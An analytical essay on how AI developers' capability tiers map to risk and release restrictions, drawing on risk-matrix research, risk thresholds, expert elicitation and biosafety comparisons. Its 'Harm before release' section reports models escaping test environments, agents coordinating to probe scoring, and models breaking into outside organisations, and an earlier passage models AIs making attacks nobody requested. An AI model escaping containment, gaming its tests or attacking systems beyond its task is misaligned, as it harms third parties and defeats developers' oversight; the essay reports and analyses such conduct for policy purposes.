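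A model's abilities in different fields can also combine. Toh and Jain give a system the highest tier that any one axis indicates, which works well if a single outstanding ability creates the danger. But many attacks need several steps. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of completing such an attack by multiplying the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

In a hypothetical attack, a model must talk an employee into revealing a password, break into a control system and then work unsupervised for several days. A rating of High in any field requires an 80 per cent success rate.

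| Model | Persuasion | Hacking | Working unsupervised | Highest rating | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 10% | 90% | 10% | High | 0.9% |
| All-rounder | 50% | 50% | 50% | Below High | 12.5% |

The all-rounder is about 14 times as likely to succeed but has the lower rating. A test of the whole attack would reveal this, and AISI uses simulated networks to test long chains of hacking steps. The danger is easier to miss when the steps belong to different fields, particularly if one of those fields has no tier, such as persuasion, which OpenAI no longer rates.

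### Users, conduct and doubt

The number of attempts depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues express this as a multiplier, set at 1 for a public API. It is below 1 when access is limited to vetted users and can be above 1 for downloadable weights. The capability tier is the same in all three cases.

The formula also counts only attacks that people start. A model that exceeds its instructions adds attacks nobody asked for, and their number depends on its propensity to do so. Suppose two models have the same High rating and each carries out a million tasks a year. If one tries to break into a system outside its task once in a million tasks and the other once in 10,000, the first makes about 1 unrequested attack a year and the second about 100. An estimate of expected harm has to include these attacks as well as those by criminals.

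A tier also doesn't show how sure the developer is of the rating. High can mean that a model has clearly crossed the threshold or that the developer can't rule out that it has. If a model that has crossed the threshold causes 20 extra break-ins a year and one that hasn't causes almost none, a model with a 95 per cent chance of having crossed it would be expected to cause about 19. A model with a 10 per cent chance would be expected to cause about 2. Both may deserve the same precautions, but someone who saw only the label couldn't tell which was expected to do more harm.

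### What the research on risk matrices shows

Engineers and safety managers have long used a related tool, the risk matrix. It is a grid with ratings for how often something happens on one side and how bad it is on the other, and each cell has a priority such as Low, Medium or High. A risk matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher priority.

Krisper retells an example in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The first leak would be rated negligible in severity and Medium in overall risk, while the second would be rated High overall. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

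Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains why ranking errors occur when risk is probability times impact and the two are independent and evenly spread. Points of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve on the grid, but the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical. The curves therefore cut across cells, and some points in a higher-rated cell have a lower risk than some points in a lower-rated cell.

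Cox also shows that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequent events tend to be mild and severe events rare. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes his example, in which frequency always equals a constant minus severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75 and both scales run from 0 to 1, with Low changing to High at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 rates Medium, but its risk (severity times frequency) is only 0.065. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales rates Low, but its risk is about 0.14. Every Medium hazard is in fact less risky than every Low one, so a person who used the matrix to choose between them would be wrong every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

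In practice the problem may be less severe. Vatanpour and colleagues rated 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated, as in Cox's case, but the matrix still separated the Low from the Medium infections correctly. They found a reversal only after adding four artificial cases based on a curve fitted to the data. But they also found a thousandfold difference in risk among infections rated Low. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

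For *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined 30 papers that used or recommended risk matrices in the oil and gas industry. According to a summary by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, they found that small changes to the category boundaries could greatly change which risks ranked first. They also describe a scale that rates every loss above $20 million as catastrophic, so a loss just over that amount gets the same rating as one of $50 billion. They found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions.

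Not all of this applies to capability tiers, which have only one dimension and so no grid for an equal-risk curve to cross. If the tests are accurate, every High model in a field is therefore more capable than every Medium one. Moving a threshold can separate two models or put them in the same tier, but it can't reverse their order.

Cox's figure of 10 per cent doesn't apply here either. If models were spread evenly over four tiers, two randomly chosen models would be in different tiers 75 per cent of the time, and the scale would rank all those pairs correctly. But if nine models in ten fall below High and the rest are High, the scale separates only 18 per cent of pairs.

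The wide categories and the open-ended top carry over, and reversals return when someone treats a capability tier as a ranking of risk. Reversals are especially likely because developers put stronger safeguards on more capable models, which creates much the same negative correlation that makes a matrix unreliable. Wren is rated High but, with its safeguards, causes 2 extra break-ins a year. A Medium model without safeguards would cause 4.5 if it raised the success rate by 0.09 percentage points for criminals who make 5,000 attempts a year. The Medium model would therefore have the higher residual risk, even though the tiers rank the two models' capabilities correctly.

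A grid of a developer's capability tiers against the severity ratings of known jailbreaks would be a risk matrix. It would have the ranking errors that Cox describes, as well as the limits of each scale.

### When a coarse scale loses nothing

A developer with only a few release options doesn't need to know the exact risk. In an invented example, a model without restrictions would cause R million dollars of harm each year, so open release costs R. Guarded release, meaning public access with safeguards, costs 2 + 0.1R because the safeguards prevent 90 per cent of the harm but cost $2 million in running expenses and lost help to legitimate users. Release only to vetted users costs 10 + 0.01R.

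| R | Open release | Guarded release | Restricted release | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 10.01 | Open |
| 15 | 15 | 3.5 | 10.15 | Guarded |
| 60 | 60 | 8 | 10.6 | Guarded |
| 300 | 300 | 32 | 13 | Restricted |

Open and guarded release cost the same when R = 2 + 0.1R, or R = 2.2. Guarded and restricted release cost the same when 2 + 0.1R = 10 + 0.01R, or R = 88.9. A scale with tier boundaries at these two values leads to the cheapest release option for every model. It puts models with R = 15 and R = 60 in the same tier, which is right for this decision because guarded release is cheapest for both.

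So three options need only two lines. If the developer could also keep a model off the market at a fixed cost of 40, a third line at R = 3,000 would be useful, because restricted release costs more than 40 above that value. Further lines would add detail without changing what the developer does.

Tiers lead to worse decisions when the lines are in the wrong places or the scale has too few of them. Suppose the developer has a single line at 20, with open release below it and guarded release above. At R = 15 it chooses open release, and its loss is 15 instead of 3.5, a difference of 11.5. At R = 300 it chooses guarded release, and its loss is 32 instead of 13, a difference of 19.

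Moving the line to 2.2 would correct the mistake at R = 15 but not the one at R = 300, which requires another tier with a stricter measure. Without that tier, the mistake grows with the harm. At R = 1,000, guarded release is worse than restricted release by 82.

These lines also mark levels of harm, which a capability test doesn't measure. If a model has an R of 60 with 1,000 attempted attacks a year, 5,000 attempts would raise R to 300 and make restricted release the better choice, but the model's capability tier would stay the same. A fixed table from capability tier to release therefore gives the best choice only while attempts and damage stay within the range it was designed for.

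### When safeguards weaken

The best positions for the lines depend on how well the safeguards work. At R = 60, the loss from guarded release is 8 if safeguards stop 90 per cent of the harm. If someone publishes a jailbreak and they stop only 60 per cent, the loss rises to 2 + 0.4 × 60 = 26. The loss from restricted release stays at 10.6, assuming the jailbreak doesn't make vetted users more dangerous, so restricted release is now the better option.

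| Share of harm stopped in guarded release | Line between open and guarded | Line between guarded and restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.3 | 20.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 88.9 |
| 99% | 2.02 | None |

With safeguards that stop 99 per cent of the harm, guarded release is always better than restricted release because it prevents as much harm and burdens legitimate users less. A developer that improves its safeguards could therefore justify wider access to a model whose capability hasn't changed, and should narrow access if those safeguards fail.

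Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their simulation, three months pass before the yearly risk exceeds the acceptable level, because attackers need time to complete their plans. A developer that could fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month would be fast enough.

The three months depend on Clymer and colleagues' example values and on a type of attack that takes at least two weeks of work. If an attacker needed only a few answers, the harm could come before the developer reacted. They leave such fast threats as an open problem. For these threats, the developer would need wider margins before release, since it couldn't count on correcting the deployment later.

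### Four ways to recover the lost information

A developer could divide its scale more finely, publish a range with each tier, rate several factors separately or estimate the risk as a number. For Wren, it might publish one of the following, all invented:

| Remedy | What the developer would publish | What readers would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| More tiers | "High, step 2 of 3" | The number of users, the safeguards and the model's conduct |
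| A range with the tier | "High; adds 1 to 4 percentage points to the chance of success" | The same |
| Separate ratings | "Capability high, exposure medium, safeguards strong, conduct good" | A rule for combining the ratings |
| A numerical estimate | "0.5 to 10 extra break-ins a year, on average 2" | Assurance that the inputs are right |

#### More tiers

Anterola and colleagues propose a scale of AI hacking ability that runs from helping with multi-stage attacks, to finding security flaws without human help, to breaking into well-defended targets alone. They track finding flaws and writing exploits separately because the two abilities improve at different speeds. Readers would learn more from seeing the two separately than from a single High tier that covers both.

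Each new line needs a test that can place models on the correct side. For their lowest step, Anterola and colleagues use AISI's simulated network attack with a fixed computing budget. A model reaches the step if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. They chose this rule so that one lucky run wouldn't decide the result, but one success in ten attempts is enough to pass, because the kind of interval they use then has a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. If the lower end had to be above 5 per cent, a model would need at least three successes in ten.

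Finer tiers also require more accurate tests. If testers' estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true value may lie anywhere in a fourfold range. In a tier that runs from 1 to 10, testers can be sure of the rating only when their estimate is between 2 and 5. If each tier covers a threefold range, they can never be sure. Krisper also notes that people find it easier to judge a scale with fewer levels. More tiers are worth this added difficulty only where the developer would treat the models in them differently.

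#### A range with the tier

A published range would show where a model stands within its tier and how unsure the developer is. For instance, in the test that Anterola and colleagues use, 2 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between 3 and 56 per cent.

The range isn't always enough for a decision. In the release example, costs rise in proportion to harm, so a developer that wants the lowest expected cost needs to know the average of R. Two models could both range from 10 to 400, but if one averages 60 and the other 120, guarded release has the lower expected cost for the first and restricted release for the second. The developer should therefore publish its average estimate too.

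This remedy takes little work when the developer already has the measurements. But words such as "meaningful" provide no unit for a range, so the developer would first have to define its threshold more exactly. It would also have to explain how success in a simulation relates to success in a real attack.

#### Separate ratings

Separate ratings would show whether a model is safer because it is less capable, because fewer people can use it, or because its safeguards are better. They would also make it easier to update one rating after a jailbreak without repeating every capability test.

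The car industry has tried something similar with the standard ISO 26262, under which engineers rate a hazard for severity, exposure and how easily a driver can control it. According to Krisper, they add the three ranks to find the required safety level. Adding ranks can make sense when each step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, such as ten, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

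Rounding each factor loses a lot of information. If four ratings each cover a tenfold range, two systems with identical ratings could differ in risk by a factor of almost 10,000. A rating can also depend on how its factor is defined. Krisper points out that exposure in a car can mean how often a situation occurs or how much of the driving time it takes up, and the choice can change the rating. For an AI model, exposure could mean the number of users, requests or hours of unsupervised work.

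Engineers also have a reason to argue over a single rank. According to Krisper, lowering a borderline safety level from D to C can halve the effort of developing a product. A Wolters Kluwer article argues that people should spend less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more time checking that the most important controls work.

#### A numerical estimate

Of the four remedies, only an estimate of expected harm puts all the factors on a common scale. Krisper prefers this approach, using a computer simulation to combine ranges or probability distributions for the inputs. Clymer and colleagues would first translate a developer's verbal risk levels into numbers. The developer would then have to show that a model with its safeguards stays below the number the developer has chosen.

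The main drawback is the work of estimating inputs that nobody has measured well. Clymer and colleagues rely partly on expert surveys for the number of attempts, the damage and the time attackers would spend. They also assume that the number of attempts stays fixed and that attackers ask a safeguarded model the same questions as an unguarded one. They admit that some of their assumptions are false and describe the result as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think such a model is generally more helpful than none. Cautious inputs would make underestimating the risk less likely, but overly cautious ones would cause false alarms and burden developers for no benefit.

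Errors in the inputs also multiply. Suppose the estimates of attempts, added chance of success and damage could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all three errors pointed the same way, R would be wrong by a factor of 27. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, so a reasonable allowance would be a factor of about 6.7.

For a model with an estimated R of 60, that allowance gives a range of about 9 to 400. The whole range is above 2.2, so the estimate is good enough to reject open release. But the range includes 88.9, so the choice between guarded and restricted release depends on how much weight the developer gives the higher values. Better data on attempts or damage might settle that choice, while another capability test could narrow only one of the three inputs.

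A developer could also keep its tiers as simple triggers for action and publish the range, the form of release and the measured strength of the safeguards alongside them. It would not have to endorse a single figure for the damage from an attack, and outsiders who disagreed about the number of attackers could redo the calculation with their own estimate.

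## Whether a capability tier justifies a restriction

A developer has good reason to tie a restriction to a capability tier if four conditions hold, and a correct rating doesn't guarantee any of them. Models in higher tiers must carry more inherent risk than models in lower ones. The restriction must lower that risk, and its drawbacks must be acceptable. Finally, no simpler measure should work as well.

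| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Higher tiers carry more inherent risk | A lower-rated model gives more attackers help they can use |
| The restriction lowers the risk | Attackers use another model, or the harm comes before release |
| The cost is acceptable | Defenders lose more protection than attackers lose help |
| Nothing simpler works as well | One rule for all models, or a control outside AI, prevents the same harm for less |

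### The case for rules fixed in advance

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, argues for them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, the "if" is a model that gives a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests that this person could be someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a "substantial chance" could mean anything above 10 per cent.

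Under the "then" clause, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such help, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

People can agree on such a rule while disagreeing about when dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects them next year can accept it, and so can someone who thinks they will never arrive and that the rule will therefore require little more than some testing. Under the rule, testers also have a clear question to answer, and the company knows which safeguards it will need by the time its models reach the threshold.

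The Frontier Model Forum adds that thresholds set in advance make companies more accountable and their internal decisions more efficient. Without them, decisions about safeguards may become ad hoc. OpenAI's response to Astra supports the point about efficiency. Within a day of finding that it could not rule out a Critical rating, the company paused work that did not meet its new security requirements. It would probably have acted more slowly if its staff had first had to agree that hacking ability mattered.

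The benefit for outside oversight has been smaller. An outsider could test a claim about Karnofsky's attacker because Karnofsky specifies the person's education, money, time and chance of success. Most published thresholds omit such details. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that "meaningful uplift" points to a real concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Outsiders can check a well-written threshold, but dividing models into tiers doesn't by itself let them check a company's decisions.

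Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He thought the commitments' long-term success would depend on outside auditors and regulation, and that governments might be able to base regulation on proven commitments within about two years. Two years later, laws require developers to publish frameworks but let them choose the thresholds, and Anthropic has dropped its original pledge to pause.

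He also thinks if-then commitments may not suit risks that build up over many small incidents. This is a serious limitation for hacking, because a single High tier may have to cover both thousands of ordinary break-ins and an attack that shuts down a power grid, which is the kind of catastrophe he had in mind.

### Starting from the risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) starts with harm instead of capability. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a developer might set a maximum number of percentage points by which a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

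Other industries already have numerical risk limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

A developer that followed this approach would first choose an acceptable level of risk. It would then trace how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm and set the capability threshold at the point where the risk would exceed that level.

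As an invented example, suppose Wren's developer accepts at most 5 extra break-ins a year and criminals make 1,000 attempts a year. Without safeguards, a model reaches that limit if it raises the chance of success by 0.5 percentage points. With safeguards that stop nine in ten attempts, it reaches the limit at 5 points. The developer could therefore start the High tier at 0.5 points and require those safeguards, and start the Critical tier at 5 points and require something stricter. Wren adds 2 points, so it would be High. If criminals made 5,000 attempts, the thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 1 point, and Wren would be Critical even though its abilities had not changed.

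Thresholds derived this way connect higher tiers with higher inherent risk, as long as the assumptions about attackers remain roughly right. They also let a developer apply the same limit on expected deaths to hacking and biology, whereas two High tiers written separately may allow very different amounts of risk. Koessler and colleagues insist that any limit on added risk should be absolute, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

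A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. To reduce this incentive, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate different stages of an attack, which makes it harder for any one of them to control the overall estimate.

The main difficulty is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

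If a developer publishes its capability estimate when it sets the threshold, outsiders have time to challenge the estimate before a product depends on it. This is one argument for basing a rule that covers many releases on an estimate too unreliable to decide a single release. However, a mistake in the estimate then affects every model the rule covers until someone corrects it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers' capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that many thresholds don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. A test that leaves out expert attackers may understate what they could do with the model.

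Risk thresholds can also help decide how much cost is acceptable. When a risk falls between the two British nuclear limits, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The invented figures put Wren's expected harm at $4 million a year with ordinary safeguards. Suppose that giving access only to vetted users would cut this to $0.4 million but cost another $8 million. Vetting would fail a simple cost-benefit test, because it would spend $8 million to prevent $3.6 million of harm. The British rule might still require it, since a cost about twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate.

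### From test scores to probabilities

To use risk thresholds, a developer needs a way to convert a test score into a probability of harm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to do this by asking cybersecurity experts. The researchers chose five exercises from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The fastest times for these five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

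The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company would complete one step of the attack, developing and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had previously put this chance at 25 per cent without AI. For each exercise, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve and estimated the group's chance with that model's help. They then discussed and revised their answers. Each exercise took 15 minutes.

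The experts put the chance at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks. They assumed the criminals could use the model's full abilities, so these are estimates of inherent risk. If the other steps of the attack stayed the same, the models of the time would make the whole attack 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely to succeed.

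These numbers come from very few people. Eleven of the twenty invited experts accepted, and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Some participants also felt inclined to give higher numbers because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed about what the exercises showed. For the fourth exercise, three people in one group gave final estimates of 55 to 60 per cent, while two in the other each gave 33 per cent. The first group thought a model able to solve such hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought real malware development is much messier than an exercise. Both groups had the same information about the model, so another test of the same kind would not have settled the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend tests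 closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies.

By July 2026, models were solving about 93 per cent of Cybench, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it as a risk indicator because it was saturated. The experts' highest range is therefore probably the most relevant to current models, but Cybench scores no longer distinguish between those models.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extended the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing to espionage. Nine human experts made estimates for one kind of attack, and language models playing the part of experts made estimates for every kind. In the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate each part of the risk at five levels of capability. These levels are in effect tiers with numerical risk estimates, and a developer could ask experts to make the same estimates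 for its own tiers.

The estimated risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine cases, and lower in the other two. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which reduced the average. For the attack that both sets of experts assessed, the humans expected much larger increases than the simulated experts, in places more than ten times as large. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

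Anterola and colleagues (2026) calculated how far a developer would have to restrict access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to keep the added harm from cybercrime below $1 billion a year. They took the world's yearly losses from cybercrime to be about $500 billion, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and made assumptions about how much such a model would add to them. Under these assumptions, the developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what they would have through a public API. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year.

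The $1 billion limit comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total for all attacks, which is a much stricter standard. They chose many of the inputs themselves, and they describe the 1.5 per cent figure as a target for auditors to check, not as evidence that any vetting programme achieves it. They found the evidence for biology too thin to support a number.

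These studies somewhat support the idea that models with more hacking ability carry more inherent risk, though they rely on expert estimates rather than observed attacks. None measures how much more risk a Critical model carries than a High one. The support is weaker in biology, where the largest public trial was too small to establish whether mid-2025 models helped novices.

### Biosafety levels and software patches

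Biologists have long used a similar pair of scales. The World Health Organization (WHO) sorted organisms into four risk groups, from those unlikely to cause disease to those that cause serious disease, spread easily and usually have no effective treatment. It also described four biosafety levels for laboratories. Many people came to believe that an organism's risk group determined the biosafety level it needed, so that a group 3 organism always required a level 3 laboratory.

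The fourth edition of the WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, published in 2020, calls this a misconception and drops the fixed match, because the risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence. Laboratories should assess their planned work and choose from core requirements, heightened control measures and maximum containment. For example, growing large quantities of an organism may call for stricter measures than running a quick diagnostic test on a sample that contains it.

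For AI, this supports judging each deployment individually instead of looking up the restriction in a table. Wren has the same tier whether it runs in a popular app or is used by five outside testers, but the risks differ. The WHO did keep a graded set of safeguards, however, and only stopped assigning them automatically based on the organism.

The comparison with laboratories fails in two ways. AI developers have few records comparable to the decades of records on accidental laboratory infections, and a new tool can make a model more capable within weeks, while most organisms will behave next year much as they do now. A developer also has more to gain commercially from a lenient assessment than most laboratories do. A fixed rule fits individual cases less well than case-by-case judgment, but a company under pressure to release a product will find the rule harder to bend.

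American rules for fixing software flaws changed in a different way. In 2019 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told federal civilian agencies to fix critical flaws in internet-exposed systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30. But severity scores measure how bad a flaw could be and don't show whether anyone is exploiting it. CISA later reported that attackers had used fewer than 4 per cent of known flaws and sometimes combined several lower-rated ones.

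In 2021 CISA issued a second directive with a catalogue of flaws that attackers had exploited. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix newer flaws in the catalogue, whatever their severity score. The first directive stayed in force, so an agency might have to fix a flaw either because it was severe or because attackers were using it.

AI developers could also tighten restrictions in response to evidence of misuse. If criminals were already using a model rated Medium in successful attacks, its developer would strengthen the safeguards without waiting for a High rating.

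The comparison with CISA works only in part, because CISA can learn from the first victims of an exploited flaw and protect the rest, while no developer should wait for the first victims of an engineered disease. A patch also usually causes legitimate users little trouble, whereas blocking hacking requests takes a useful tool away from defenders. Evidence of misuse is therefore a better trigger for restrictions aimed at ordinary cybercrime than for those aimed at biological weapons, where a developer has to restrict a model based on its capability, before any misuse occurs.

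### Harm before release

In the summer of 2026, models caused harm while companies were still testing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model got out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

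Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had reached the internet during tests and broken into outside organisations. AISI then reported that models from both companies had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations during testing.

Limits on who may use a model after release could not have prevented this harm. Tests of hacking ability can also be more dangerous than ordinary use, because testers may switch off a model's refusals, give it hacking tools and tell it to attack a target.

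The existing tiers should have led to limits on testing, but the rules attached to them don't clearly cover it. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in hacking. A test with 1,200 agents is large by any ordinary standard, but OpenAI could argue that a test doesn't count as internal use. Google DeepMind sets no specific condition on internal use of a model at its Critical level for hacking. A restriction that begins only when a model receives its rating also comes too late for the tests that determine the rating.

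During testing, a developer could close this gap by assuming that a new model belongs to the highest tier not yet ruled out. The successor to a High model might then be tested from the start under the containment meant for Critical models. This precaution would have been useful at OpenAI, which had underestimated the unreleased model.

Limits on testing also need to account for how many agents are running. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to leave the test. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one of 1,200 tries is about 70 per cent. With 10 agents, the chance is about 1 per cent, although the model and its tier are the same.

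For many tests, a simpler rule would work at least as well as a tiered one. Developers could isolate every test of hacking ability from outside systems, whatever the model's rating, and have an independent party check the isolation before the test starts. Anthropic's incidents happened in misconfigured tests, and a higher rating would not have corrected the configuration. Isolation makes some tests less realistic, but it doesn't limit the public's use of the model.

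John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies had warned others about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier but had not acted on the warning themselves. He wants outside oversight, and the incidents strengthen his argument because the public depends on companies to contain their tests but cannot see how well they do it.

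### When other models catch up

A restriction on one company's model loses much of its effect once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months for hacking tasks.

Nick Mo, chief executive of Ridge Security Technology, argued in August that open models already had abilities similar to Astra's and that criminals were using copies with the refusals removed. The measured lags suggest he overstated how close open models were to Astra, but an open model that is months behind may still be good enough for many attacks.

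The case for delaying attackers by a few months is stronger because developers can repeat the delay with each new model. Suppose the harm attackers can do with the best model available to them doubles every four months. Keeping them four months behind would halve the harm at any given time, and keeping them seven months behind would cut it to about 30 per cent of what it would otherwise be. The reduction would last as long as capabilities kept growing at that rate and developers restricted each new model.

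Defenders can also use the time to fix flaws. In the invented example below, defenders with early access to a restricted model use it to find and fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month.

| Time until attackers get an equal model | Flaws left if defenders fix 15% a month | Flaws left if defenders fix 3% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 52% | 89% |
| 7 months | 32% | 81% |

With fast repairs, attackers who get the model after four months find about half as many flaws as they would have found on the first day, but with slow repairs they find nearly all of those flaws. The restriction is therefore much more useful if the developer gives early access to people who can repair widely used software, and if everyone else installs the repairs.

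The argument against restricting a model to buy time is that those repairs are slow, and defenders outside trusted-access programmes immediately lose the chance to use the model to prepare. When an open model with the same abilities arrives, it may lack monitoring or effective refusals. People may also be less ready for it than if they had met those abilities gradually in a model that a company could monitor and withdraw.

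For hacking, the better choice depends mainly on how quickly defenders can act. A short restriction is easier to justify if defenders get early access. Once an equally capable open model exists, the reasons for blocking defenders become much weaker, so the developer should review the restriction then. OpenAI's competitor clause permits changing the restriction but does not require it.

A delay of a few months helps defenders less in biology, because that is little time to develop a vaccine or change how suppliers check their customers. But it still shortens the period in which an attack could happen. If public access to a model carried a 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack that killed 10,000 people (again invented), a delay of four months would save about 33 lives on average. That saving would easily justify refusing requests for help with weapons, which hardly any legitimate users make.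 It might not justify blocking most biological research, since delays to medical work can also lead to deaths.

### Simpler measures

Developers may not need tiers for some kinds of help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares proposals for AI red lines with the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit some risks outright instead of managing them. A developer could likewise forbid all its models from helping any user with biological weapons.

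Such a ban would forbid the same help for every model, so the developer would not need the tier to decide what to forbid. The tier would still help the developer decide how much effort to put into enforcing the ban. For a weak model, trained refusals might be enough. A model that could guide a novice through making a weapon would also need monitoring, adversarial testing and strong protection for its weights.

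A flat ban works less well for hacking because defenders and attackers often need the same help. A weak model's explanation of a known flaw may be harmless and useful to many people, while a strong model that can carry out a whole attack needs much closer control. A developer that wants to allow such explanations but limit such attacks will find it hard to avoid some grading by capability. A threshold based on training compute would be simpler, but it can't distinguish a skilled hacking model from a large translation model.

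Controls outside AI may sometimes prevent more harm than either tiers or bans. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky notes that strict enough limits on key materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis could make some weapons infeasible to produce even with expert advice. These limits would work equally well against an attacker with an open model, and would not depend on a developer rating its own model correctly. But governments and suppliers have to put them in place, and until they do, a developer with a dangerous model ready for release would still need its own restrictions.
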